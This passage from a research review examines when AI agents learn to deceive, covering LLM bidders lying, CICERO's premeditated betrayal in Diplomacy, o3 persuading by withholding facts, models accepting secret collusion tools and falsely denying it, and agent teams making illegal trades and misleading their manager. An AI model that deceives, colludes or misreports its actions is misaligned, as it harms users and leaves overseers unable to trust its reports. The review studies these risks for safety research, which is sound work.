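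Ying and colleagues then varied the guidance that three of the models received before revising their strategies. Neutral guidance told them only to do better. Honesty guidance warned them that getting caught in a lie would ruin their reputation. Deception guidance told them to win "at all costs". These models already had permission to deceive. The rates given for each condition come from different models:

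| Guidance | Share of turns with a false claim | False claims per session |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 82% (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen3-Max) | About 3.7 |
| Honesty | About 40% (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Kimi K2) | 5.3–5.4 (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Kimi K2) |
| Deception | 70% (Kimi K2) | 5.5 (Kimi K2) |

Honesty guidance roughly halved the share of turns with a false claim, but the turns that still had one contained more false claims. Ying and colleagues interpret the higher count as greater rhetorical effort, although they define it as a count of lies. Gemini won every contract under honesty guidance, and Kimi won 90% under deception guidance.

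The models also tried their revised strategies in nine new scenarios. Gemini and Qwen won every contract with strategies developed under deception guidance, while Qwen won 67% with a strategy developed under honesty guidance. Ying and colleagues conclude that deception transfers more easily than honesty and is an evolutionarily stable strategy. The second claim is too strong, because each model revised its strategy only once and no population of strategies evolved. The client also couldn't check claims or remember who had lied, so unlike the cooperators in McNally and Jackson's model, it never became more suspicious.

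Some of the figures are also inconsistent. When each bidder sends just one message, the share of sessions with a false claim should equal the share of messages with a false claim, but the reported figures for Qwen are 94% and 70%. Small differences between conditions are therefore weak evidence.

The study shows that competition can make language models deceive more, and that they needed little insight to do so. The client had announced its budget and deadline, so a bidder only had to claim it could meet them.

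### Rewarding agents for misleading others

Agents that learn from scratch may not discover deception so easily. In *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games*, Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser (2022) built a game in which four blue soldiers try to rescue a general, a red soldier tries to find and shoot the general, and a neutral green player cuts down trees. Only red can see which team each player is on, so the blue players have to work together without knowing who is on their side. This gives red a reason to pretend to be on another team.

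Aitchison and colleagues gave red a bonus for moving other players' beliefs away from the truth, a method they call Bayesian belief manipulation. Before the bonus can be calculated, the agent has to estimate how likely an observer thinks a red player would be to take a certain action, and how likely the observer thinks the action is overall, given what it currently believes about the agent's role. Dividing the first by the second gives

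*ρ* = *P*(action | red) / *P*(action).

By Bayes' rule, an observer that sees the action multiplies its belief that the agent is red by *ρ*. The bonus is −log *ρ*, so the agent gains when *ρ* is below 1 and loses when it is above 1.

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 20% chance that the agent is red, and expects a red player to shoot 60% of the time and any other player to shoot 10% of the time. The overall probability of a shot is then 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.2, so *ρ* is 3. A shot would raise the observer's suspicion to 60% and give red a bonus of about −1.1. If the 60% and 10% were the other way round, as they might be for walking towards a tree, *ρ* would be 0.2, suspicion would fall to 4%, and the bonus would be about 1.6.

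This calculation requires second-order theory of mind. Shooting towards the general gives red away only if the observer knows that red can see the general, so red has to estimate what the observer believes about what red sees. During training, a separate part of the network learned to make these estimates.

With the bonus, red behaved more deceptively. Blue players gave other players' true roles an average probability of 0.62, compared with 0.71 without it. Guessing from team sizes alone would give 0.66. Aitchison and colleagues say that observing a deceptive red player left blue worse off than observing nothing, but with four training runs per group, the margins of error are too wide to be sure. Red's average score improved from −8.7 to −7.2, on a scale from −10 to 10, so it still usually lost.

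Without the bonus, red didn't learn to deceive, even though deceit would probably have helped it. The blue players, who had to recognise each other, learned to behave honestly. The green player, which was neutral, gradually became deceptive without any bonus. Aitchison and colleagues suspect that green was protecting itself from being mistaken for red, which was pretending to be green.

The experiment shows that a model of other agents' beliefs can be used to train deception, but not that the trained agent needs one. Aitchison and colleagues discarded the belief-estimating part after training, and the agent played without it. The agent may still have tracked beliefs in some form, or it may have been following habits that the bonus had reinforced.

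### Persuading people without asking what they think

*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a persuader needs to understand its target. The persuader tries to get the target to choose one of three policy proposals. Each proposal affects three things, for example the safety of AI systems, how fast companies develop them, and public trust in them. The persuader knows all nine effects. The target doesn't know four of them, and at first prefers a proposal the persuader doesn't want.

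The target will switch to the persuader's proposal if it learns two particular facts. But if it learns everything, it will choose the third proposal, which the persuader doesn't want either. To succeed, the persuader has to withhold information so that the target makes a choice it would have rejected if fully informed. Such withholding can be deception even if everything the persuader says is true.

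In the first experiment, Moore and colleagues compared people with o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from April 2025, as persuaders in about 200 games per condition. The target was a program that responded only to relevant facts. It answered questions truthfully but gave no information unless asked. Persuaders either saw the target's information and preferences or had to ask about them.

In the second experiment, people played the target using values the researchers assigned them. In the third, they acted on their own values.

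| Target | Persuader | Success when the target's mind was hidden | Success when it was revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | o3 | 6% | 65% |
| Program | People | 29% | 22% |
| People with assigned values | o3 | 51% | 66% |
| People with assigned values | People | 34% | 35% |
| People with their own values | o3 | 43% | 94% |
| People with their own values | People | 37% | 54% |

When o3 had to discover what the program knew and wanted, it did no better than chance, since revealing random facts would persuade the program up to about 10% of the time. With human targets, o3 did at least as well as human persuaders in every condition, but its lead was statistically significant only when the targets' knowledge and values were revealed. The 94% figure comes from only 18 games.

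When the program's mental state was hidden, o3 asked about 4.7 questions per game, compared with 6.1 for people. But it revealed 5.3 facts per game, compared with 2.5 for people, and so often gave away facts it should have withheld. Moore and colleagues suggest that o3 relies on associations between what people say and do, without a causal understanding of how beliefs lead to choices. They also acknowledge that it may have struggled to plan several steps ahead, or to deal with a target that gave it so little information.

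o3's success when the program's mind was revealed deserves more attention. In two thirds of those games, it worked out from the target's knowledge and values which facts to mention and which to leave out. Someone who wants to mislead a well-understood target needs exactly this skill. What o3 lacked was the ability to find out about the target first.

A persuader often doesn't need to ask people what they want, because they may reveal it in their own questions, such as "Which option should I pick to maximize environmental benefits?" With role-playing targets whose mental states were hidden, o3 asked an average of only 0.4 questions per game and still succeeded about half the time.

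Moore and colleagues also calculated what the program would have chosen after each of these conversations. It would have chosen o3's proposal in only 2% of them. The figure was the same for human persuaders, who had succeeded 29% of the time against the program itself. So people, too, seem to plan around a target's beliefs when they have to and rely on other means when they don't.

When two proposals looked equally good, the program kept its first choice, whereas a person might go along with the persuader, so part of this difference has nothing to do with rhetoric. Human targets almost never made a worse choice than the program would have made, and in 19% of games they made a better one. The persuader's proposal was often better for the target than the target's original choice, though not as good as the one the target would have chosen with all the facts. As with extortion in the prisoner's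 dilemma, whether the persuader harmed the target depends on what the outcome is compared with.

There is therefore good evidence that o3 can persuade without much theory of mind, but weaker evidence that it can deceive without it, because some of these targets benefited from being persuaded.

### Signalling to partners and rivals

Yan and colleagues compare helpful and misleading signals more directly in a two-box game. The agents either cooperate or compete, and the informed agent's instructions either ask it to model the other's beliefs or don't. Each of the four combinations has 50 trials.

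The models that process images and text had trouble both sending and reading signals. Most didn't move or look consistently towards either box. The 14-billion-parameter InternVL, one of the larger models, gave clear signals when cooperating, but its partner, run by the same model, didn't reliably follow them, so even a well-planned false signal would have had little effect.

The hybrid system with a hand-built belief module was the exception. Without belief modelling, it went towards the prize in the competitive game, and the other agent followed. With belief modelling, the other agent tended to choose the opposite box. The deceiver still mostly looked towards the prize, so it may have misled the other agent through its words or facial expressions.

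Yan and colleagues also trained two InternVL models to imitate the hybrid system's actions. The smaller model became better at misleading, with its success rate rising from about 40% to 70%, but both models became worse at cooperating. Some of the larger model's cooperative signals pointed the wrong way. Imitating individual actions may have taught the models deceptive moves but not when to use them.

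These results can't show whether deceit requires theory of mind, because the study assumes that it does. Under its scoring, a competitive agent without belief modelling behaves correctly if it gives away where the prize is, and would fail if it misled its rival by some learned trick.

### Are language models harder to catch?

The party game Mafia depends on deception. Two of ten players secretly belong to the mafia. Each day everyone talks and votes to eliminate someone, and each night the mafia kill another player. In *Hidden in Plain Text*, Kao, Vats and Davis (2026) had copies of GPT-4o play 35 games and compared them with 28 games played by people. Another language model, GPT-4-Turbo, read the daytime conversations and guessed who the mafia were.

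In the language models' games, it named at least one mafia member correctly 52% of the time and both 8% of the time. In the human games, the figures were 59% and 13%. Kao and colleagues conclude that the language models deceived better than people.

That conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. Random guessing would name at least one correctly 38% of the time in the language models' games and 40% in the human ones, so part of the gap comes from the number of players. With so few games, the rest of the gap could easily be due to chance. The gap also reversed in the few games that lasted four days, where the detector did better on language models (78%) than on people (63%).

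More importantly, a liar's chance of getting caught also depends on the other players. All ten players in the first set of games were copies of one model, so the mafia may have blended in because everyone talked alike. The detector also relied partly on other players' votes and accusations, which are less useful if the innocent players are poor judges. The language models also wrote much longer messages, at about 110 words each compared with 6 for people. Human judges, or games that mix people with language models, would give a better comparison.

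### Is theory of mind a bottleneck?

If a lack of theory of mind limits deceit, agents that understand others better should deceive better, and deceivers should fail when a target's beliefs are hidden from them. Teaching young children about minds did make them lie more in the candy game, and o3 failed against the program whose beliefs it couldn't see. If general persuasiveness matters more, a deceiver should do well without knowing much about its target. The bidding models' lies and o3's success with people fit this second explanation better.

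These findings conflict less than they seem, because the tasks require different amounts of knowledge. A bidder who has read the client's requirements can lie about meeting them without thinking about the client's mind. In Moore and colleagues' game, what the target knows and values changes every time, and the wrong fact can make the attempt fail. Theory of mind should therefore matter most when targets differ from each other, have no reason to reveal what they want, and check what they hear.

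Many people whom an AI system might try to deceive tell it what they want, often in detail, because they expect help. Their cooperation gives the system much of the information it would otherwise have to infer through theory of mind. It could therefore exploit a trusting user without being good at working out what a guarded stranger thinks.

If language models can already deceive trusting people without using much theory of mind, cooperative training that improves it may not add much to that danger. Such training could matter more when the targets are cautious, such as a negotiator who keeps quiet or an auditor who asks unexpected questions.

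Researchers could test this by having Hua and colleagues' models, with and without training in reasoning about a counterpart, try to persuade Moore and colleagues' program and then people. If weak theory of mind is what limits the models, the training should help most against the program. If it helps equally with both, the models have probably just become more persuasive in general. Testing a third model, trained on a cooperative task in which each partner knows something the other doesn't, would show whether cooperation can build the same skill.

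o3's particular weakness may also be easy to train away. It often lost to the program by saying too much, and Hua and colleagues' much smaller model learned to stop giving away its target price after imitating examples of negotiation. Knowing what to keep quiet about in Moore and colleagues' game is harder, because the right facts depend on the target, but newer models could do much better at it than one from April 2025.

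## When cooperating agents mislead outsiders

An agent that has learned to work with others might turn that skill against a partner or a stranger. Cooperation could also lead to deceit more directly, because two agents that work well together can cooperate to deceive a third.

Agents that share a reward gain nothing by deceiving each other, but they can still gain by deceiving outsiders. Suppose A and C know which of three boxes holds a prize. B will open a box only if both of them point to it, and they share a reward whenever B opens an empty one. A and C will point to the same box half the time if each picks an empty one at random, and every time if they can agree beforehand. The game is fully cooperative for A and C, and they fool B more often when they coordinate better.

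### How CICERO played Diplomacy

The best-known case is CICERO, an AI system that Meta built to play the board game Diplomacy. Seven players compete for territory on a map of Europe. Before each turn they talk privately in pairs, then reveal their orders at the same time. Nothing forces them to keep their promises. Players rarely gain much territory without allies, since equally strong forces block each other. As *Should I Trust You?* (2025) notes, players who team up against others have to do so in secret.

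*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes how CICERO combined a language model with a planner. The language model learned to write messages from 40,408 online games between people. The planner predicted what each player would do and chose CICERO's orders. It judged positions using estimates learned through self-play, with a penalty for straying too far from how people play. For each message, the planner gave the language model a set of orders for CICERO and the recipient, and the language model wrote the message to match those orders.

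If CICERO and an ally planned an attack, the planner had to account for the fact that the target wouldn't know about the attack. It based its prediction for each player on that player's conversation with CICERO. The designers built in this simple way of tracking who knew what, so CICERO didn't learn it by cooperating.

### What its makers did to keep it honest

People often lie in Diplomacy, including in the games CICERO learned from. To teach the language model to write messages that matched a plan, the researchers had to label the messages in those games with plans. If they had labelled a lie with what the liar went on to do, CICERO would have learned to promise one thing while planning another. So they used a separate model to label each message with the orders it implied.

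Brown, Dinan and colleagues (2022) left the most suspicious 5% of turns out of this labelling model's training data (*Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*). A turn was suspicious if a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn" was likely to follow it.

During play, CICERO based its messages on the orders it currently intended to give. A filter removed messages that seemed to contradict those orders, though in a test it caught only 65% of contradictory messages. Another filter made CICERO less open by blocking messages that would lower its expected score, such as warnings to the target of an attack. Brown and colleagues acknowledged that similar technology could be used to teach someone a skill or to defraud them.

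These measures tied CICERO's messages to its current plan, but they did little to tie later plans to earlier messages. CICERO replanned every time it sent or received a message, and chose the orders *a* that maximised

*u*(*a*) + *λ* log *τ*(*a*).

Here *u* is the expected value of the orders, *τ* is the estimated probability that a person would give them after the same conversations, and *λ* is 0.003. Suppose people in CICERO's position would keep a promise 90% of the time and break it in one particular way 1% of the time. The logarithms of these probabilities differ by 4.5, so CICERO would break the promise if doing so raised its expected value by more than 0.0135, or 1.35 percentage points if we measure value as a share of the total score.

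### France, Germany and England

CICERO played 40 games against 82 people, who didn't know one of their opponents was an AI. It averaged 25.8% of the score, while the people averaged 12.4%. Bakhtin and colleagues called CICERO "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners".

In *AI Deception*, Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) looked through the transcripts and disagreed. In one game, CICERO played France and decided with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then told England that it would help defend the North Sea if anyone invaded. Once England believed this, CICERO told Germany that they were ready to attack. Germany was a human player, so a person and an AI system deceived England together.

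*Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI* quotes Mike Lewis, one of CICERO's creators, as saying that it was "designed to never intentionally backstab". Lewis had attributed apparent betrayals to changes of plan, saying that CICERO's messages matched its plans when it sent them. Andrew Goff, a Diplomacy expert who worked on the project, told Vice, for *Meta's Board Gaming AI Learned Not To Lie*, that CICERO did better when it didn't lie.

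Park and colleagues reply that a change of mind can't explain this case, because CICERO made its promise to England only after planning the attack with Germany. They call it "premeditated deception".

*We need to talk about Cicero*, a post on the forum LessWrong, considers a possible defence of CICERO's messages in this episode. CICERO could have changed its plan after each message, so each might have matched its plan when sent. Even its remark to Germany that England expected CICERO's support might have referred to a plan it had since dropped. The post accepts that this is technically possible but calls the defence absurd.

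The messages alone can't show what CICERO planned when it wrote to England, though a log of its intended orders could. Whatever CICERO planned, its promise gave England a false belief, so it was deception under the definition used here if CICERO gained from it. The plan matters more for deciding how to prevent such cases. If CICERO planned the betrayal all along, the checks on its messages failed. If it kept changing its plan, those checks may have worked as intended, and CICERO needed a stronger reason to keep its promises.

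### How often CICERO deceived people

In *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues ran 24 new games in which CICERO filled 99 places and people filled 69. This time the people knew an AI was playing. A program compared players' stated plans with their final orders.

CICERO broke a commitment in 0.76% of its messages to people, compared with 1.5% of messages between people. But it also sent about twice as many messages per game as a person did. Including messages to other copies of CICERO, these figures work out to nearly the same number of broken commitments per game, about 1.3 for each CICERO player and 1.4 for each person.

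These figures are also rough. In a test sample, only 51% of the broken commitments the program flagged were real, and the program missed 29% of the real ones. It checked only one message back, so it couldn't detect false offers of alliance or longer schemes like the one against England.

People suspected CICERO of lying in 14.4% of its messages, twice the rate for messages from other people. This is weak evidence that CICERO lied more than people did, because people were bad at spotting lies. They caught only five of the 45 lies that other people admitted telling.

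CICERO was also less persuasive than people. Its suggestions changed a person's orders 10.9% of the time, compared with 21.1% for other people's suggestions. Jonathan May, one of the researchers, says in USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024) that its messages are things Diplomacy players have said before and don't reflect what it is doing. CICERO still won 20 of the 24 games, probably because of its tactics. It could take part in a joint deceit but doesn't seem to have been especially good at deceiving people, so Park and colleagues' description of it as "an expert liar" seems too strong.

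Newer general-purpose language models also break promises in Diplomacy. In *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025), the average share of promises broken ranged from 35% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 51% for Kimi K2. CICERO's rate is a share of messages, so we can't compare it directly with these figures. Some of the broken promises may have been mistakes.

### Whether language models choose to collude

CICERO needed allies to do well in Diplomacy. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) instead tested whether language models would accept a secret advantage that they could refuse. The models played two four-player games, one based on bluffing and one in which players compete for apples but all benefit from keeping a river clean. Each model could accept a private channel or private strategic advice to share with a partner of its choice, if that partner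 agreed. The standard offer explicitly described the tool as secret and unfair to the other players.

Ten of the twelve models accepted both tools at least 98% of the time. The other two, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, always refused, but not when the offer left out the language about unfairness:

| Offer | Qwen2.5-72B | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openly unfair | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 100% / 100% |
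| Neutral wording | 58% / 90% | 100% / 49% | 100% / 100% |
| Raises ethical concerns | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

The first figure in each pair is the acceptance rate for the channel and the second is for the advice.

When Zeng and Rudzicz used the same neutral wording to offer harmless tools, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted only 0–37% of the time, so a general readiness to accept tools doesn't explain the change. The models' instructions explain part of their willingness to collude. Without an instruction to maximise survival and points, GPT-4.1 accepted the advice only 14% of the time, though it still always accepted the channel. The eight models with public parameters behaved the same with or without that instruction.

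Four newer models (GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5) always accepted the channel when the offer was neutral and didn't mention an evaluator. Their responses to openly unfair offers varied widely. Opus 5, for example, always accepted the channel and always refused the advice.

Zeng and Rudzicz then asked the newer models whether they had accepted a tool. In 72 of 456 cases involving the secret tools, the model falsely denied it, nearly always when the questioner couldn't check. Opus 5 never denied accepting a tool. The two OpenAI models did so only for secret tools, but Sonnet 5 also denied accepting fair ones, so its denials weren't specific to collusion.

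A model can be willing to collude but bad at it. When GPT-4.1 accepted an offer of advice, it chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its partner 97% of the time. Claude always refused, so only 3% of GPT-4.1's offers led to an alliance. GPT-4.1 had no record of how other models had responded, but it also failed to predict that Claude would refuse.

Zeng and Rudzicz used only four small models to test what happens after an alliance forms. In the bluffing game, partners with a private channel raised their scores from about 10 to 32 points per game. Nearly three quarters of their private messages included a promise not to challenge each other's bluffs, which probably explains much of the gain. The models needed no extra training to coordinate this well.

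The players in these games were rivals, so they had a reason to collude. In *Colosseum*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) instead used tasks in which all the agents were supposed to cooperate. They gave two agents a private channel without telling them to collude, and compared them with agents who all talked in public. They report increases in the pair's advantage, but the main comparison used only ten random seeds with two runs each, so small increases could be due to chance.

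### Joint false accounts

In *When Agents Collude*, Onyame, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams of three in a simulated investment firm. The agents received a private tip about a coming merger, and trading on it would be illegal. In a team, one agent gathered information, another recommended a strategy, and the third decided whether to trade and reported to a manager. The agents were not told to use the tip, hide it or coordinate a false account. The experiment covered seven models, four sets of instructions and five kinds of pressure, with 100 runs for each combination.

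Single agents made the illegal trade in 35.4% of runs, and teams made it in 68.2%. The agents also misled the manager about the trade, and continued to do so under direct questioning, in 31.0% of single-agent runs and 62.2% of team runs.

But the teams weren't much more deceptive than single agents after making an illegal trade. About 91% of both gave a misleading report, and of those, 96.5% of single agents and 99.8% of teams stuck to it. If the teams had deceived at the single agents' rates after trading, their overall deception rate would still have been about 60%. More than 90% of the increase in deceit therefore came from the teams making the illegal trade more often.

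Dividing the work may have caused that increase. The first agent's job was to pass on relevant market information, both public and private, which may have made the tip look like a normal part of the team's work. To separate this from any effect of cooperation, the researchers would have needed to test a single agent that performed all three roles in turn. They let one small model's teams discuss the decision freely. When the firm's survival was at stake, 78% of these teams kept up the deception, compared with 85% of teams that worked in a fixed order, so freer discussion didn't make them more deceptive.

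Onyame and colleagues then trained the models on general examples of honesty, such as admitting to an earlier lie, none of which involved trading. They also used a method called PACT, in which each model wrote its own responses and was trained to make its word choices more like those of an honesty-trained model, which was usually smaller than the model being trained.

| Persistent deception, share of all runs | Single agents | Teams |
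|---|---|---|
| Before honesty training | 31% | 62% |
| After training on examples | 16% | 30% |
| After PACT | 6% | 15% |

Accuracy on tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge changed little, so the training probably didn't work by making the models less capable overall. This suggests that developers can reduce joint deceit by training each agent to be honest. However, Onyame and colleagues measured deception in only one scenario and didn't test whether the trained models still worked well together on legitimate tasks.

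### What this implies about cooperative training

None of these experiments trained agents on a shared reward and then tested whether they deceived outsiders more. CICERO learned from a competitive game. The language models could already work together, and most of them had a reason to collude, such as a higher score or a threat to their firm. The results show that agents can use cooperative skills to deceive others, but not that learning to cooperate makes them more likely to do so.

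Cooperative training might still help agents deceive outsiders together more than it helps them deceive a partner. Colluding partners can keep sharing information and dividing up work as they did in training, whereas an agent that deceives its partner has to use what it knows about that partner in a new way. Colluding partners also may not need a detailed model of the outsider. For instance, the trading teams' manager hadn't seen the private tip, so a false explanation of the trade could work without any special insight into the manager's beliefs.

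## What this means for research on cooperative AI

Cooperative AI research looks for ways to help people and machines improve their joint welfare. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) set out the field's agenda and described four abilities that cooperation needs: understanding other agents, communicating with them, making commitments they will believe, and building institutions such as norms and laws. For example, a self-driving car has to judge whether a pedestrian looking at a phone has noticed the car. Another driver may let the car change lanes only if it can credibly promise to keep moving.

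Some research on cooperative AI is about tools that help people cooperate, such as translation software and reputation systems, and doesn't involve training agents. Evidence that cooperative training teaches agents to deceive would therefore count against only part of this research.

### What the founders conceded

Dafoe and colleagues accepted from the beginning that the skills they wanted to develop could do harm. They define coercion as using threats or force to get something from someone. Knowing another agent's weaknesses helps an agent coerce it, and the ability to make believable promises also lets an agent make believable threats. They wrote that agents may acquire coercive capabilities "as a byproduct of learning cooperative capabilities".

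When interests partly conflict, an agent that wants to cooperate has to send messages that others will take as honest and notice when others are lying. A deceiver needs the same abilities. Dafoe and colleagues also suggested that competition between groups may be a good way to teach cooperation, in which case it could be hard to train cooperative skill without also training coercive and competitive skill. They based their argument on what the skills have in common, not on experiments that trained one and measured the other.

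### Do gains in coercive skill cancel out?

Dafoe and colleagues answer this worry with the hypothesis that large increases in cooperative skill tend to leave people better off overall, provided that many agents share in them. Cooperation by definition benefits those who cooperate, so any harm falls on outsiders, and they expect the benefits often to outweigh that harm. They add that larger cooperative groups seem to have done better than smaller parasitic or rival ones, from cells that joined into bodies to tribes that joined into states. But the success of larger groups doesn't show that everyone they absorbed was better off.

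"Open Problems in Cooperative AI" argues that gains in coercive skill tend to cancel out, while gains in cooperative skill add up. Two chess players who take the same lessons are no more likely to beat each other than before, but two negotiators who both get better at finding deals both benefit.

A made-up example shows how much this depends on both sides improving. Two agents make a deal worth 10 points and split it equally. For each unit of manipulative skill one agent has over the other, it gets one more point and the other gets one less. Training then raises the value of the deal to 14 points and gives each trained agent four more units of manipulative skill. If both agents are trained, their manipulative skills cancel out and each receives 7 points. If only one is trained, and this is enough to raise the value of the deal, that agent gets 11 points and the other gets 3. The untrained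 agent ends up with 2 points fewer than before, even though the deal is worth more.

Training an AI system changes the system but not the people who talk to it. Dafoe and colleagues limited their hypothesis to broadly shared gains, so it offers little reassurance when only the system improves.

Street (2024), in *LLM Theory of Mind and Alignment*, considers what might happen if a language model understood people better than they understand each other. Most people can follow about five nested mental states, counting their own thought, which this report calls fourth-order theory of mind. A model that could follow more could reason about people in ways they couldn't follow. Street also cites simulated negotiations in which agents scored higher when they nested more mental states, up to five. Street argues that the risk of a model deceiving, manipulating or out-negotiating its users grows as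 its inferences become more accurate and deeper.

How accurately a system models people is probably a more pressing concern than how deeply it reasons about them. In Devaine and colleagues' simulations, players gained less from opponents far below their level than from those just below. But a system doesn't need to reason far more deeply than people if it has accurate information about what they want. When OpenAI's o3 had access to what people knew and valued, it persuaded them far more often than human persuaders did.

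Street also worries that people without a capable assistant would be at a disadvantage against those who have one. Giving everyone equally good assistants might remove that disadvantage, but it wouldn't protect people from their own assistants.

Even between equals, skill at detecting deception may not fully offset skill at deceiving. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes research on spoofing, a way of misleading other traders in a financial market. Spoofers could adapt to avoid better and better detectors, but their spoofing then worked less well. This supports the idea that detection can offset deception, at least where someone keeps improving the detectors. However, in McNally and Jackson's model, deceivers and wary cooperators can coexist, and both remain worse off.

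Dafoe and colleagues recognise that the argument works best for skills that only move wealth from one agent to another. For destructive skills, they rely on deterrence, noting that leaders with nuclear weapons have become more careful about attacking each other. Deterrence works poorly against deceit because the victim has to discover it before retaliating.

### The case for differential progress

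The Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research in the field, is more cautious in its teaching material. It says that practically every ability to influence what others learn, believe or do is dual-use. An AI system with goals its developers didn't intend would be much more dangerous with such abilities. The Foundation therefore advises researchers to be very careful about advancing these abilities until they are confident of solving alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

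This caution extends beyond theory of mind. Punishment upholds social norms, but an extorter can use it too. The course introduces a similar problem with commitment through a research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk. Agents that can bind themselves to keep a promise may also race to bind themselves to a threat. In the game of chicken, for example, a driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel wins because the other driver has to swerve, but if both do it at once, they crash.

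The proposed answer is differential progress, which means developing protective technology sooner and dangerous technology later. The Cooperative AI Foundation gives the example of developing seat belts before fast cars. Its *New Directions in Cooperative AI* (2022) describes a seminar in which Jesse Clifton and Sammy Martin applied the idea to cooperation, arguing that the Foundation should concentrate on skills that reliably improve social welfare. On this view, a researcher can't justify work on theory of mind just by showing that it helps agents cooperate.

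Clifton and Martin also pointed out that we can't tell whether progress is differential without measuring it. Suppose one training method raises a model's cooperation score by 20 points and its deception score by 15, while another raises cooperation by 12 and deception by 1. The second method looks better, even though it produces less cooperation. But the choice also depends on how much harm each extra point of deceptive skill does, and on whether the model would soon have acquired that skill anyway.

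*Cooperative AI*, a personal post by a member of the Foundation's staff, relies partly on that last point. It acknowledges that cooperation requires "the very same capabilities" as deception, manipulation and extortion, but argues that the field should study these capabilities and steer them towards beneficial uses because people outside the field are already developing them.

That defence is reasonable for research on large language models, which learn about trust and deceit from text anyway. It is weaker for methods the field invented, such as opponent shaping, which can also teach agents to exploit naive learners.

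The Cooperative AI Foundation admits it has no clear idea of what differential progress would look like in cooperative AI, and it invites proposals to study whether, and how far, beneficial cooperative abilities can be developed ahead of harmful ones. In practice, researchers consider the risks whenever they choose a topic or decide whether to publish.

### Changing the rules instead of the agents

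Dafoe and colleagues suggested looking for abilities that help cooperation more than coercion. One candidate is skill at "cheap talk", meaning messages that are free to send and don't bind the sender. A listener can ignore such messages if they do more harm than good.

Being able to ignore messages limits a listener's losses but doesn't make the speaker honest. As in the box-pointing game, the listener may still do best to follow a speaker who sometimes misleads it. The listener also has to notice that something is wrong, and people who played Diplomacy with CICERO missed most of each other's lies.

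Other proposals change what agents gain by cooperating. Dafoe and colleagues thought commitments that require several parties to agree, such as legal contracts, might favour cooperation more than commitments an agent can make alone. They also suggested mediators and reputation systems to encourage honesty. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested versions of these ideas with six language models and four games in which each player is tempted to defect.

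In their prisoner's dilemma, players get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Suppose a mediator announces that it will cooperate for both players if both let it choose, and defect for the one who does if only one does. Using the mediator is then never worse than choosing for yourself. If your partner uses it, you get 2 by using it too, and at most 1 otherwise. If your partner doesn't, the mediator defects for you, which is what you would have done anyway.

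A contract could require a lone defector to give the other player 2 points. Defecting against a cooperator then earns 1 point instead of 3, while cooperating earns 2 whatever the other player does.

*A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* (Tewolde, 2026) reports the results on a scale where 0 is the outcome when everyone defects and 1 is the outcome when everyone cooperates. It also describes a simulation of selection in which models that earned more became more common.

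| Rules | Average score | Score after selection |
|---|---|---|
| The plain game | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| Mediator | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contracts | 0.801 | 0.999 |

Models did much worse with reputation. They scored 0.321 when they changed partners each round and saw a new partner's recent record, and only 0.227 when they could also trace how that partner's former partners had behaved. This is surprising because the extra history should help a player tell a selfish refusal from a justified one, as Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues' agents did.

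Tewolde and colleagues suggest that models do better when they can easily see how the rules change their options. A contract states the new payoffs, whereas models have to interpret a record of past behaviour. When relying on reputation, the models expressed uncertainty about others' intentions far more often than under any other rules. They usually justified their choices at least partly by self-interest.

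The two best methods, contracts and mediators, required little reasoning about what other agents think. If these methods can get selfish models to cooperate, developers have less need to train models to understand each other, and so less risk of building skills that help models deceive. But the results apply to particular designs in simple games. A different reputation system, perhaps one with agreed norms for judging past behaviour, might have done better.

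The study also did not test these rules against deceptive agents. Tewolde says that researchers still need to do this, and to check whether stronger agents exploit weaker ones or collude against outsiders. An agent that understands a contract better than its partner might persuade the partner to accept a bad one. A contract can also work well for the agents that sign it while harming everyone else, as a cartel does.

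Letting agents prove what they say also reduces the need for trust. Suppose used cars are worth $10,000, $8,000 or $6,000, with equal numbers of each. Buyers who can't tell them apart will pay the average, $8,000. The owner of a $10,000 car can get more by showing an inspection report. Buyers then expect cars without reports to be worth $7,000 on average, so the owner of an $8,000 car shows a report too. The remaining cars must be the cheapest, so buyers learn what each car is worth without having to judge anyone's honesty.

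Hammond and colleagues think that AI agents might sometimes provide such proof more easily than people do, because others can inspect their code. This works only if the inspection takes little effort and is hard to fake. Inspection would also do little to help a user judge advice on matters that nobody can check.

### Training for honesty

Developers can also try to change how a model tends to use its skills, for example through honesty training. In Onyame and colleagues' study, such training made teams of agents deceive their manager much less often.

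Tewolde and colleagues object that prompts and training for good conduct depend on every developer or user choosing to apply them. Someone running an open marketplace can't assume that all the agents in it have had such training. But the objection matters less when the concern is whether a company's model will deceive the company's customers, because the company controls the model's training.

Good tendencies may also fail to last. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes in which language models played a repeated cooperation game and passed successful strategies on to later generations. Claude groups kept cooperating about 80–90% of the time, GPT-4 groups started at around 70% and declined, and Gemini groups often fell below 60%. Hammond and colleagues say the models had similar capabilities at the start, so their tendencies probably explain much of the difference.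 These models are old, and the ranking may not apply to their successors.

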